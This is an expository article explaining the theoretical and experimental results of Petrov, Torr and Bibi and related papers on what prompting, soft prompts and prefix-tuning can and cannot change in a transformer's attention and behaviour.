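# What prompting and prefix-tuning can and cannot change in a transformer: the results of Petrov, Torr and Bibi

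## The methods compared and what a prefix does to one attention layer

Prompting and prefix-tuning adapt a large language model to a task without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. The user puts a context in front of the model's input: an instruction, a few worked examples, or a string of learned vectors that correspond to no words. This takes far less computation than retraining and often works about as well. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) examine how such a context can affect attention, the step in which a model combines information from different words. They find that a context cannot change the relative attention over the content that follows it, and can only bias the output of an attention layer. It can therefore bring out skills the model already has, but these methods "may not be able to learn novel tasks that require new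 attention patterns".

When Petrov and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2023, its abstract called learned contexts strictly less expressive than full retraining and said they could not learn tasks that require new attention patterns. Expressiveness is the set of functions a method could produce with the best possible settings, whether or not training finds them. The April 2024 abstract says learned contexts are "potentially less expressive" and "may" be unable to learn such tasks. Both versions contain the same algebraic result about a single attention layer, which nobody disputes. The dispute is over what that result implies about the abilities of a whole model, and Petrov, Torr and Bibi later complicated that inference with proofs about specially built networks.

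### How a transformer processes text

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. It then passes the resulting sequence of vectors, one per position, through a stack of layers.

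Each layer first uses attention to move information between positions, then applies a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, to each position separately. In standard designs, attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector already at that position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It picks the next token from those scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

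The result about prefixes depends on the details of attention. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head has three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. Multiplying the vector x_j at position j by these matrices gives a query q_j, a key k_j and a value v_j. To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query q_i with the key of every position it may read. In models that generate text, those are position i itself and the ones before it. The head scales each dot product by the square root of the key's length d and exponentiates it, which gives a positive score:

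e_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

It then divides each score by the sum of all of them. This is the softmax function, and it turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

A_ij = e_ij / (e_i1 + e_i2 + … + e_ip)

The output t_i is the weighted average of the values under these weights, that is, the sum of A_ij v_j over all positions j. Queries and keys determine only how much each position's value contributes to the output.

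Because the attention weights add up to one, a new position can gain attention only by reducing the weights of the other positions, and it reduces them all by the same proportion. Everything below follows from these two facts.

### Ways to adapt a model

Full fine-tuning continues training on examples of the new task and may change every weight in the model, so each task requires its own complete copy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves most of that storage by freezing the original matrices and adding a correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, which are the only weights trained. In the common setup, described by He, Ma and colleagues (2021) in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, LoRA corrects the query and value matrices.

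The other methods leave all weights as they are. Prompting places ordinary tokens before the content, meaning the user's input and whatever the model has written in response so far. In-context learning is prompting with worked examples, each an input with its correct answer. The word "learning" can mislead, because the weights stay frozen and only the model's hidden states change as it processes the prompt (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

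Soft prompting, also known as prompt tuning, replaces the token embeddings of a prompt with vectors that an optimizer has adjusted to make the desired answers likely. These vectors can lie anywhere in the embedding space, so they need not match any real token.

Prefix-tuning extends this to every layer of the network. It puts learned vectors in front of the content at each layer, which gives the attention there extra keys and values that the model did not compute from any text. Li and Liang (2021) introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning* to save storage. When they used GPT-2 to turn tables into text, they trained only about 0.1% as many parameters as the model has (250,000 against 345 million for one dataset) and got results comparable to full fine-tuning. Petrov and colleagues group prompting, in-context learning, soft prompting and prefix-tuning as "context-based fine-tuning".

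### Why a limit on prefix-tuning binds the other methods

Any prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors equal the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Any soft prompt is a prefix whose vectors at each deeper layer equal what the frozen model would have computed at those positions. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point using the cache of keys and values that a model stores as it processes text. When a prompt contains worked examples, the frozen weights compute their cache entries, whereas prefix-tuning sets entries directly. In-context learning is therefore prefix-tuning with a particular prefix and no optimization.

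So if no prefix can do something, no soft prompt or ordinary prompt can do it either. This is why Petrov and colleagues could study prefix-tuning alone and apply its limits to soft prompting and prompting.

Some evidence suggests that the methods differ in practice. Petrov and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied one learned vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and their search was not exhaustive. Li and Liang compared full prefixes with vectors trained only at the input. On a dataset of restaurant descriptions, the full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, and ten input vectors scored 62.2.

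*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which a soft prompt can be copied into a prefix. The copying works when the prompt comes first and each position reads only earlier ones, because the states at the prompt's positions then depend on the prompt alone. The content must also keep the same position numbers whether it follows the soft prompt or the prefix. In models where every position reads every other, the copying fails from the second layer on. Li and colleagues add that nobody has proved in general that prefix-tuning is strictly stronger than soft prompting, though it is in a one-layer example. The argument about limits depends only on every prompt having an equivalent prefix, not on prefix-tuning being strictly stronger.

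### One prefix vector in one head

Take a single head and put one learned vector s in front of the content. The head treats s like any other position and gives it a key W_K s and a value W_V s. For a query at position i, the prefix gets the score

e_is = exp(q_i · W_K s / √d)

The scores of the content tokens stay as they were, since each depends only on the query and on that token's own key. What changes is the sum in the denominator, which grows by e_is. Write Z_i for the old sum. The prefix's share of the attention is

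a_i = e_is / (Z_i + e_is)

and the new weight on content token j is

e_ij / (Z_i + e_is) = (e_ij / Z_i) × (Z_i / (Z_i + e_is)) = A_ij (1 − a_i)

The factor (1 − a_i) is the same for every j, so the prefix shrinks all content weights by the same proportion and leaves the ratio between any two of them as it was in the pretrained model. In the paper's example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad" among the words of a sentence, no prefix can make it attend more to another of those words.

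The output follows from the weights. The prefix contributes its value times its share, and the old output t_i survives at reduced strength:

new output = a_i W_V s + (1 − a_i) t_i

Suppose three content tokens have exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 1, and a prefix vector has an exponentiated score of 10. For simplicity, let the values be single numbers.

| Position | Score | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix | Value |
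| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix | 10 | none | 0.50 | 4 |
| Token 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |

Half of the attention goes to the prefix, and the rest is still split 6:3:1 among the other three positions. The output changes from 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.7 to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 2.85.

"Bias" is a slightly loose word for this, because the prefix also scales down the original output. The output moves along a straight line from t_i towards W_V s, and a_i is the fraction of the way it goes. The content doesn't change the end point W_V s, but it does change a_i, because tokens whose keys match the query strongly make Z_i large and leave less attention for the prefix. If the content scores had added up to 90 instead of 10, the same prefix would have taken a tenth of the attention.

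The formula also means that a head's output can reflect more of the prefix only by reflecting less of the input. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that prefix-tuning has a very limited effect on current large models, and they propose a variant that takes the prefix out of the attention computation.

Junxian He and colleagues derived this formula in 2021, for prefixes of any length, and used it to show that prefix-tuning resembles methods that insert small trainable modules into a network. Petrov and colleagues cite that derivation and go on to ask what the formula implies for expressiveness.

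### What full fine-tuning can do instead

Full fine-tuning changes W_Q and W_K, which determine how queries are compared with keys. The score that position i gives token j depends on x_i · H x_j, where H = W_Qᵀ W_K. Fine-tuning replaces H with H + ΔH, and the extra term x_i · ΔH x_j can differ for every pair of positions, so it can raise one token's weight relative to another's. The term that a prefix adds depends on the query and on s, but not on j. LoRA can change relative weights as full fine-tuning does, since even a small correction to the query matrix changes H. Fine-tuning can also change W_V, which determines what each token passes on when the head attends to it.

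The restriction on a prefix appears only when the content varies, since a prefix with a suitable value and enough attention could move the single output in the example above from 1.7 to any other number. If tokens 1 and 3 exchange their values, making the values 5, 2 and 1, and all keys stay the same, the pretrained head's output rises from 1.7 to 3.7. With the prefix in place it rises from 2.85 to 3.85, half as much. Under any other single prefix vector the rise is 2 × (1 − a_i), which is always positive. If fine-tuning had instead reversed the scores to 1, 3 and 6, the same exchange would lower the head's output from 3.7 to 1.7. No prefix can produce that fall, because the head would have to attend more to token 3 than to token 1, the reverse of what it learned in pretraining.

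A prefix can change the output of a layer with several heads somewhat more than the one-head formula suggests. Petrov, Torr and Bibi apply the formula to each head separately, and each head has its own a_i. A prefix can therefore take nearly all the attention in one head and very little in another, which changes how much each head contributes to the layer's output. Within each head, the ratios between the attention weights on the tokens after the prefix stay the same. But if one head attends more to small numbers and another to large ones, the prefix can select one pattern by reducing the other head's contribution.

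### Longer prefixes

With n prefix vectors s_1 to s_n, each takes its own share a_im of the attention from position i, and the output of the head becomes

new output = a_i1 W_V s_1 + … + a_in W_V s_n + (1 − a_i1 − … − a_in) t_i

The content weights again shrink by a common factor, which is now one minus the prefix's total share of the attention. The added vector is a linear combination of W_V s_1 to W_V s_n, so in each head it lies in a subspace of dimension at most n.

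Where the bias lies within that subspace depends on the query. If one query scores two prefix vectors at 9 and 1, the mixture is nine parts of the first value to one of the second, and a query with the scores reversed gets the opposite mixture. Since queries come from the content, a long prefix can push different inputs in different directions. The abstract's phrase about biasing outputs "in a fixed direction" is therefore literally true only of a prefix with one vector, and the conclusion's description of a direction from a subspace is more accurate. Petrov, Torr and Bibi point out that the modification can have full rank once the prefix has as many vectors as the head has dimensions, which is 64 for a model of width 768 with 12 heads. A long enough prefix can thus remove the restriction on direction, but not the restriction on relative attention.

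Trained prefixes may not use this freedom. Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix of ten vectors for GPT-2 on a dataset of texts labeled by emotion and recorded how the last input position divided its attention among the ten. In the first layer, the division was almost constant across inputs, so the prefix acted much like a single vector. Some other layers varied more; in the third, the shares of three of the ten positions varied widely. They suspect that two requirements conflict, since the same vector s must produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that points in the right direction. This explanation fits their formulation, but it fits less well when the keys and values are separate free parameters, as in the version that Gupta and colleagues use. The experiment is also weak evidence about prefixes in general, because it covered only one prefix and one dataset.

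### The check on LLaMA

Petrov and colleagues also compared the formulas with a real model. They put a prefix of length one into the first layer of LLaMA and ran it on a sentence from a table-to-text dataset. For the twelfth head of that layer, they plotted the attention with and without the prefix, rescaling the with-prefix weights on the content to add up to one. The two plots are the same. They then predicted the head's outputs by scaling down the pretrained outputs and adding the prefix's value in proportion to its attention, and the predictions matched the actual outputs.

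This confirms that the paper's simplified transformer omits nothing that affects the identity in LLaMA's first layer. The result was almost certain because LLaMA uses softmax attention, and it doesn't show which tasks a model can learn through a prefix.

### Where the result holds exactly

The identity compares a head with and without the prefix, holding the query, content keys and content values fixed. Li and colleagues state that the content attention therefore keeps the pretrained model's ratios only at the lowest layer that has a prefix. For a prompt or a soft prompt, that is the first layer of the network, where the content vectors are still plain embeddings.

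Even in the first layer, "the same content" needs careful definition. A prompt moves the content to later positions, which changes the content vectors in models that mix position into the embedding. For those models, the comparison must keep the position numbers fixed. In LLaMA, attention scores depend only on the distance between tokens, so the shift makes no difference. The content also includes the model's own response. If a prompt leads the model to write a different first sentence, later positions attend to different text, and the theorem's comparison no longer applies.

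The result also covers suffix-tuning, which places learned vectors after the input at every layer, because those vectors are constants regardless of position. It does not cover ordinary prompts or soft prompts placed after the input, such as an instruction typed below a pasted document. Their tokens can attend to the input, so from the second layer on their keys and values depend on it, and so does the added vector. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such suffixes are more expressive than prefixes.

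The exact guarantee holds only for the first layer when the prompt is in the usual place. That layer's altered outputs feed into the second layer's queries, keys and values, so the attention ratios there can change.

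## What has been proved about whole networks

Petrov and colleagues worked out how a prefix in the first layer changes attention in the second, for a simplified network with no MLPs, residual connections or normalization. By the one-layer formula, a one-vector prefix turns each first-layer output t_i into

x_i = a_i μ + (1 − a_i) t_i

where μ is short for W_V s and a_i is again the prefix's share of the attention. Leaving out a constant scale, the second layer scores position j for a query at position i by x_i · H x_j, where H is that layer's own matrix. Substituting for x_i and x_j gives a sum of four terms:

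| Term | What the product in brackets depends on |
| --- | --- |
| a_i a_j (μ · H μ) | Neither position (a constant) |
| (1 − a_i) a_j (t_i · H μ) | The query position only |
| a_i (1 − a_j) (μ · H t_j) | The key position only |
| (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j) (t_i · H t_j) | Both (the pretrained score) |

The third term alone can change which content token gets more attention. Suppose all vectors are single numbers and H is 1. If the query is 1, token A is 2 and token B is 1, then A scores 2 and B scores 1, so A gets more attention. Now add a prefix with μ = −5 that receives half of the attention at every position. The query becomes −2, A becomes −1.5 and B becomes −2. A now scores 3 and B scores 4, so B gets more attention.

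The prefix leaves H unchanged, which limits what it can do. In the pretrained network, the margin of A over B is t for a query of size t. With the prefix, the margin is 0.25t − 1.25, which favors B for both t = 1 and t = −1 but still rises with t. Fine-tuning could set H to −1, so that the margin favors B for t = 1 and A for t = −1. No prefix that takes the same share everywhere can do that, because it multiplies the slope by (1 − a)², which is never negative. Petrov and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning can change how query and key interact, while a prefix only adds terms that depend on one or the other.

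The four terms don't bound what a prefix can do in a real network, and Petrov and colleagues write only that prefix-tuning "appears" less expressive. The shares a_i and a_j depend on the content, so the added terms combine information from both positions. If the prefix took 80% of the attention at A and 20% at B, those tokens would become −3.6 and −0.2, and the slope would turn negative. Real transformers also have an MLP between the two attention layers, which can respond nonlinearly to the shifted vectors.

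They give one case where a prefix certainly fails. Suppose all information has to pass through an MLP, and one of that MLP's layers has only zero weights. The MLP then erases the input, and no prefix at any layer can recover it. They concede that ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce such an MLP. But the example shows that universality can't hold for all weights, so each positive result below has to be restricted to specified weights.

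### One vector as a lookup table

Two of those positive results are in the same paper as the limit on attention. The first is about a model that generates text with no user input. For any vocabulary of V tokens and any length N, Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer that can produce any of the V^N possible sequences, depending on a single soft-prompt vector. Using an ordinary token in its place would give at most V sequences, because a deterministic model always continues a given token the same way.

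The vector has one entry per output position. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the vector for the output token 3, then 8, then 1 is (0.2, 0.7, 0). To produce the second token, one attention head copies the vector and another adds 1 to the second entry, which gives (0.2, 1.7, 0). The MLP then subtracts 1 from every entry and sets negative results to zero. This leaves only 0.7, which the MLP decodes as token 8.

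The second theorem adds a user input of one token, and the model replies with one token. There are V^V ways to assign a reply to each possible input, and one soft-prompt vector can select any of them. The vector has one entry for each possible input token, whereas in the first theorem it has one for each output position. Both constructions need only one attention layer with two heads and a three-layer MLP, but the embedding must have as many dimensions as the vector has entries.

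Neither theorem conflicts with the one-layer result, because the heads never have to redistribute attention among content tokens. One head always attends to the learned vector and the other to the current position. Petrov and colleagues doubt that the theorems matter much in practice. Real models learn from ordinary tokens and don't work by looking up answers in a table, and someone who already had a table of all the correct answers would not need a learning algorithm.

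The tables also grow quickly. For two-token inputs, each entry must encode a complete map from the second token to the reply, so it needs V^V distinguishable values, where V is the vocabulary size. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each entry needs about 144,000 decimal digits of precision.

### A prefix as a set of samples

A better construction would interpolate between known answers instead of storing every one. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) used this idea in their follow-up paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, to prove that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function.

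Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), defines a universal in-context approximator as a model with fixed weights that can approximate every function in a class, to any precision, when only its prompt or prefix changes. The weights are fixed before the target function and the permitted error are chosen, so a smaller error may require a longer prompt but never a larger model. Yihan Wang and colleagues had already proved a universality result for soft prompts in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023). Petrov objects that their construction enumerates all possible functions at a chosen precision, so a smaller error requires a different and deeper model.

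Kernel regression shows how one head can approximate a function. This statistical method estimates a function at a new point by averaging its known values, with more weight on nearby points. A Gaussian kernel gives a point at distance r the weight exp(−r²/2h²). The bandwidth h determines how fast the weight falls with distance. Suppose the function is x² and its values are known at 0, 1 and 2. At the query 1, where the true value is 1, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives the middle point a weight of 1 and each outer point a weight of 0.135, so the average is about 1.21. With a bandwidth of 0.25, the weight of each outer point falls to 0.0003 and the average is about 1.0007.

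A narrower kernel doesn't help halfway between points, so more precision also requires more points. At 1.5, the same narrow kernel averages 1 and 4 and returns 2.5, while the true value is 2.25. Adding points at 0.5 and 1.5 lowers the estimate to about 2.30.

Softmax attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights. Each prefix vector can represent one known point, with its key encoding the location and its value encoding the function's value there. The content token supplies the query. The correspondence is exact on a sphere, because for vectors of length one the squared distance is 2 minus twice the dot product, so a larger dot product always means a nearer point. Petrov's thesis states the one-head theorem for smooth functions on such a sphere, in any number of dimensions. Longer vectors produce larger dot products, which make the kernel narrower.

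In this construction, nearly all attention goes to the prefix, so the head's output is almost entirely the "bias" of the one-layer formula. That bias can approximate any smooth function of the query, because the query determines the proportions in which the head mixes the prefix values. How the head divides the remaining attention among the content tokens makes no difference. Petrov likewise explains that his two results are compatible because the construction relies on how the user's input attends to the prompt.

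One head is not enough when the answer depends on several content tokens. If two inputs end in the same token but differ earlier, they have the same query at the last position, so a prefix of any length moves both outputs towards the same point. Both outputs can reach their chosen targets only if the line from the first output through its target meets the line from the second output through its target. In three or more dimensions, most pairs of lines never meet. Wang and colleagues proved a limit of this kind in 2023. If a single transformer layer satisfies certain conditions, there are datasets that no soft prompt of any length can make it memorize.

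Petrov and colleagues show that depth removes the obstacle, because a prefixed transformer can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function if its depth grows linearly with the sequence length. Their proof uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, by which every continuous function of several variables can be written using sums and continuous functions of one variable. The required depth doesn't depend on the desired precision. They also give bounds on how long the prefix must be.

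*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) considerably lowers the upper bound on the number of prompt tokens needed, using an eight-layer transformer whose first layer has a specially designed activation function. Petrov and his co-authors also proved universality for recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a fixed-size state instead of using attention. They wrote a small programming language whose programs compile into network weights, and used it to program the approximators.

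### How the authors changed their view

In the first version of the original paper, from October 2023, Petrov and colleagues left the universality question open but called it "not of practical relevance". They wrote that even a universal prefix would need far more parameters than comparable methods. The sequel followed in February 2024. In the April 2024 version of the original, they dropped that remark and added a footnote on the new result. They also changed the conclusion, which had called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, to say that it "appears to be still less expressive", and softened the abstract similarly.

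The April version keeps some of the earlier wording. Its introduction still calls full fine-tuning "strictly more powerful" and says that context-based methods "cannot learn completely new behaviors", and its discussion still calls a prompt "strictly less expressive". Neither version gives a reason for the rewording, so the timing of the sequel suggests, but does not prove, that it prompted the change.

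Petrov writes more openly in his thesis about changing his mind. He set out to prove a fundamental limit on prompting, not knowing that he "would eventually prove [himself] wrong". The result about attention fell short of such a limit, so he looked for two functions that no single transformer could express through prompts alone. After several failed attempts, he tried to prove the opposite and made quick progress. He now holds that in-context learning can be as expressive as retraining "from a representational standpoint". His claim is that some fixed set of weights allows this, which doesn't imply that any existing language model has such weights.

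### Random weights

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, also object that earlier proofs rely on particular weights that training may never find. Their own theorem is about a very small, untrained model with one single-head attention layer, where every weight is drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. They prove that, with probability one, soft prompts can make this model approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions.

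The proof again turns attention into kernel regression. For each known point, Hsu and Lai solve a small system of linear equations to find a prompt vector whose scores match the Gaussian kernel and whose value matches the function at that point. A solution exists whenever a certain matrix built from the weights has full rank, and this holds almost surely for random Gaussian weights. Raising the scores of all prompt vectors by the same constant keeps the query token's attention to itself near zero.

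They also calculate how many prompt vectors are needed. If the function has a bounded slope and its inputs lie on a curve, cutting the squared error to a quarter takes eight times as many vectors, apart from logarithmic factors. If the inputs vary in ten dimensions instead of one, it takes about 4,000 times as many. The vectors also have to grow longer. In the version with fixed weights, for a curve that stays within distance 1 of the origin and a prompt of 1,000 vectors, the constant added to each of the prompt's attention scores is 150, which multiplies their exponentials by roughly 10^65.

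Hsu and Lai call pretraining "optional" in the sense of approximation theory, which is correct for their setting but easy to read too much into. The content in their model is a single query token, so there is no relative attention among content tokens to preserve, and the result does not weaken the one-layer limit. The prompt also contains samples of the target function, so whoever writes it must already know the function's values at many points, and the model only interpolates between them.

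### What the proofs assume

The universality theorems differ most in who chooses the weights and how much content the model has to handle.

| Result | Weights | Context | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any output sequence | Built by hand | One soft-prompt vector | None |
| Any map from token to token | Built by hand | One soft-prompt vector | One token |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | Chosen for a given precision | Soft prompt | Sequence of fixed length |
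| Functions on a sphere | Chosen once, one head | Prefix | One vector |
| Sequence-to-sequence functions | Chosen once, depth linear in length | Prefix | Sequence of fixed length |
| Hsu and Lai | Random, one layer | Soft prompt | One vector |

Several of these proofs depend on numbers that real hardware and real models restrict. Petrov says his own work ignores rounding errors, residual connections, normalization layers and position encodings. Normalization matters most for the kernel construction, because it limits how long the vectors can be and therefore how narrow the kernel can become. Hsu and Lai track the length of their vectors, but their model has no normalization layer to limit it.

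None of the six results covers ordinary text prompts, but a counting argument gives a hard limit for those. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible prompts of n tokens, so they can select at most V^n behaviors from a deterministic model. There are V^V maps from one input token to one output token. For every map to be selectable, prompts need at least V tokens, which is 32,000 for LLaMA's vocabulary. For two-token inputs, the minimum is V², or about a billion. These limits hold for any weights, hand-built or trained. Soft prompts have a similar limit at finite precision, because n vectors, each containing d numbers of b bits, can hold only n × d × b bits.

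The count applies to arbitrary maps, most of which are long lists of unrelated answers. Tasks that people care about usually have a short description, and a short prompt may be enough if the model's weights can already turn that description into the right computation. Petrov leaves open whether gradient descent finds such weights, both for small models and for those trained on internet-scale data.

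## What training experiments found

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on simple digit tasks, so they knew exactly which tasks each model's training had covered. They then compared what a prefix and a change to the weights could each add.

### Reversing a sort

The first model had one layer with one attention head. It learned to sort ten random digits from 0 to 7 into ascending order and got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. Petrov and colleagues then tried to get it to sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85%, and the model no longer sorted in ascending order at all. Prefix-tuning with a single vector scored 0% across ten random seeds.

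The attention weights matched the one-layer formula. When the pretrained model wrote its first output digit, it attended mostly to the smallest digits in the input, and full fine-tuning reversed this. With the prefix, the model still attended to the zeros. For the input 2, 6, 0, 1, 4, 6, 3, 0, 1, 2, it began its answer with 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, while the fine-tuned model began with 6, 6, 4, 3, 2.

The formula alone doesn't imply this failure, because an MLP follows the attention layer, and some MLPs could recover the largest digit even from a mixture in which it has little weight. The comparison is also lopsided, because fine-tuning could change every weight in the model, while the prefix was a single vector.

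### Choosing among four tasks

The second model had one layer with four heads and learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2 to every digit. Each training example showed one of the four answers, chosen at random, and nothing in the input indicated which one. The pretrained model therefore got each task right 22% to 25% of the time. Training a separate one-vector prefix for each task raised accuracy to 95% for sorting up, 90% for sorting down, 95% for adding 1 and 98% for adding 2. With each prefix, accuracy on the other three tasks fell to about 1% or less.

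This model already had the attention patterns it needed. One head attended first to small digits, one attended first to large digits, and two attended to the input in order. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer works on all four answers in parallel and places them in different subspaces of the residual stream. In their explanation, the MLP then selects one answer, and the prefix acts as a "task selector" by pushing the attention layer's output in a direction that the MLP associates with one task.

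To test this, they recorded the attention layer's output at the last input position for ten sequences. Without a prefix, the outputs showed no relation to the task the model went on to perform, but with the four prefixes they clustered by task. The one-layer formula predicts clusters for almost any set of different prefixes, since each prefix moves the outputs towards its own fixed point. The clusters therefore don't show that the MLP uses the shift to choose a task. A prefix might instead work by taking most of the attention in the heads that aren't needed for the task. Adding the shift directly to the layer's output, with no prefix present, would help distinguish the two explanations.

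### Tasks absent from pretraining

Petrov and colleagues next took a deeper model, pretrained on the same four tasks, and prefix-tuned it on two new tasks with twelve vectors per layer. Accuracy reached 93% on sorting up and then adding 1, but only 1% on the "double histogram", which replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. For example, 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A transformer with two layers and two heads can solve this task exactly, but it has to match equal digits and count them, which none of the four pretraining tasks requires.

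Another experiment supports the idea that prefixes can combine learned skills. The model was pretrained on seven tasks, which included adding 1 but not adding 2 or 3, and prefixes could then make it add 2 or 3.

To check whether the prefix had too few parameters to learn the double histogram, Petrov and colleagues trained LoRA with the same number. LoRA reached 92% accuracy and the prefix 0%. The paper gives the model 40 layers where it reports the 1% result and 4 layers where it reports the LoRA result. Petrov repeats both layer counts in his thesis, so there may have been two models, or one count may be a misprint. The conclusion holds either way, because prefixes of 10, 50 and 100 vectors also failed on the double histogram in models with 4, 16 and 32 layers.

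The LoRA result shows that a shortage of parameters cannot fully explain why the prefix failed. It is also evidence against the idea that the prefix failed because it could not edit attention directly. Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the MLPs, which left every query and key matrix and the first layer's attention unchanged. LoRA could therefore change attention only by changing the inputs to later layers, which a prefix can also do. But LoRA can teach an MLP a new function of each token's vector, while a prefix can only mix learned vectors into the input of frozen MLPs.

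The gap was just as large for vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues trained a 4-layer model on 4,921 English words, spelled letter by letter, until it gave the German translation of 99.3% of them. They then tried to switch it to Spanish:

| Method | Trained parameters | Training steps | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix of 66 vectors | 67,584 | 100,000 | 0.18% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 66,780 | 50,000 | 94.8% |

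The prefix's 0.18% accuracy comes from about ten words, such as "solar" and "orbital", that are spelled the same in both languages. These accuracies are for the word pairs used in training, so they measure memorization and not the ability to translate new words.

### Results that fit less well

One result seems to contradict the idea that prefixes can only combine pretrained skills. In a filtering task, the model must replace with 0 every digit that occurs fewer than N times, where N is the first digit. The sequence 2, 5, 5, 3, 2 becomes 2, 5, 5, 0, 2. This requires counting, as the double histogram does, yet prefixes of 100 vectors reached about 50% in the 16-layer and 32-layer models. Petrov and colleagues call this surprising and take it as a hint that composition "does not fully explain" which tasks a prefix can learn.

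The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because a model can get many of these answers right without counting. If N is 0 or 1, the answer is a copy of the input. If N is 5 or more, the answer is nearly always all zeros, since few random sequences of ten digits repeat one digit that often. If the digits are uniformly random from 0 to 7, these two rules give the right answer about 62% of the time. The paper's task list also describes this task differently, as comparing the size of each digit with the first, which requires no counting.

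Longer prefixes and larger models didn't always help either. On a task that takes each digit modulo the first, the 4-layer model did better with 50 prefix vectors than with 100. The 32-layer models often did worse than the 16-layer ones, though Petrov and colleagues were able to run only one seed at that size. With 50 vectors, the 32-layer model failed to sort in ascending order, sort in descending order or add 1, all of which were pretraining tasks.

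### Limited expressiveness or failed training

Successful training proves that a suitable prefix exists, but none of the failures above is direct evidence about expressiveness, because the optimizer may have missed a prefix that would work.

Some of these results look like failures of training. A prefix of 100 vectors can imitate one of 50 if the extra vectors receive almost no attention, so the best possible accuracy should never fall as the prefix grows. A measured drop therefore suggests a problem with the optimizer. The optimizer is also the likely cause of the 32-layer model's trouble with its own pretraining tasks, since prefixes of other lengths did bring out those skills. Training found a GPT-2 prefix that used little of its available subspace, but other prefixes of that length might use more.

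The failures on the double histogram task are stronger evidence of a real limit. Prefixes failed at three lengths and three model sizes, while the same training procedure usually worked for the pretraining tasks. Bad luck therefore probably doesn't explain the failures, but the optimizer could still have a systematic problem with tasks of this kind.

Several controls could separate the two explanations, and Petrov and colleagues report none of them:

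- Someone could build a model in which a known prefix computes the double histogram, and then train a prefix for it from a random start. If training failed there too, the original failure would be weak evidence of a limit.
- In the one-layer sorting model, the prefix is a single vector, so a search from thousands of starting points is feasible. A proof that no vector works would be better still.
- For the vocabulary test, one could start with ten word pairs and then try a hundred. A prefix that had merely run out of room should have learned some Spanish words before reaching its limit, but it learned almost none beyond those it could copy from English.

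### Prompts as evidence about a coin

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) chose coin-flip tasks for which they could calculate the best possible result, which makes failures easier to interpret. They start from the observation that a model trained to predict sequences from many sources learns to approximate a Bayesian predictor. This predictor starts with a prior over the sources, based on how common each was in training, and updates it with every token. On this view, a prompt is extra evidence about which source the text comes from.

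In this view, if the target is a single source that the prior includes, a long enough prompt of ordinary tokens can make an ideal predictor nearly certain of it. Prompting may fail if the target requires behavior unlike anything in pretraining. It may also fail if the target is a mixture of sources, because more evidence usually narrows the prediction to one source.

Genewein and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on flips of coins with every possible bias. After seeing h heads in n flips, an ideal predictor for such coins gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads.

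The first target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made both networks predict it optimally, but none of the 64 possible prompts of six flips did. One head in six flips, for example, gives a 25% estimated chance of heads, and the next few flips can still change that estimate.

The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from either a coin that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 80% of the time. If the first ten flips include seven heads, someone who knows that only these two coins exist should put the chance of another head at about 80%. The pretrained predictor's estimate is 8/12, or 67%, because it gives weight to all the coins in between. No prompt of extra flips can remove that weight while leaving both the 20% and 80% coins possible. Soft prompts improved the predictions but didn't make them optimal in either network,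 even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning made them optimal in both networks, and LoRA did so in the transformer.

The theory covers only prompts made of ordinary coin flips, so the failure of soft prompts is an experimental finding, and it could be that training failed to find a soft prompt that works. The experiment is better controlled than the double histogram one, because Genewein and colleagues repeated each run ten times and the same procedure had found an optimal soft prompt for the single coin.

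They regard the results of Petrov and colleagues as consistent with their own, but their experiment points to a broader cause than attention, because the LSTM, which has no attention, failed on the same target. Pretraining had covered the 20% coin and the 80% coin, so a model can be pretrained on every component of a task and still be impossible to prompt into the right combination.

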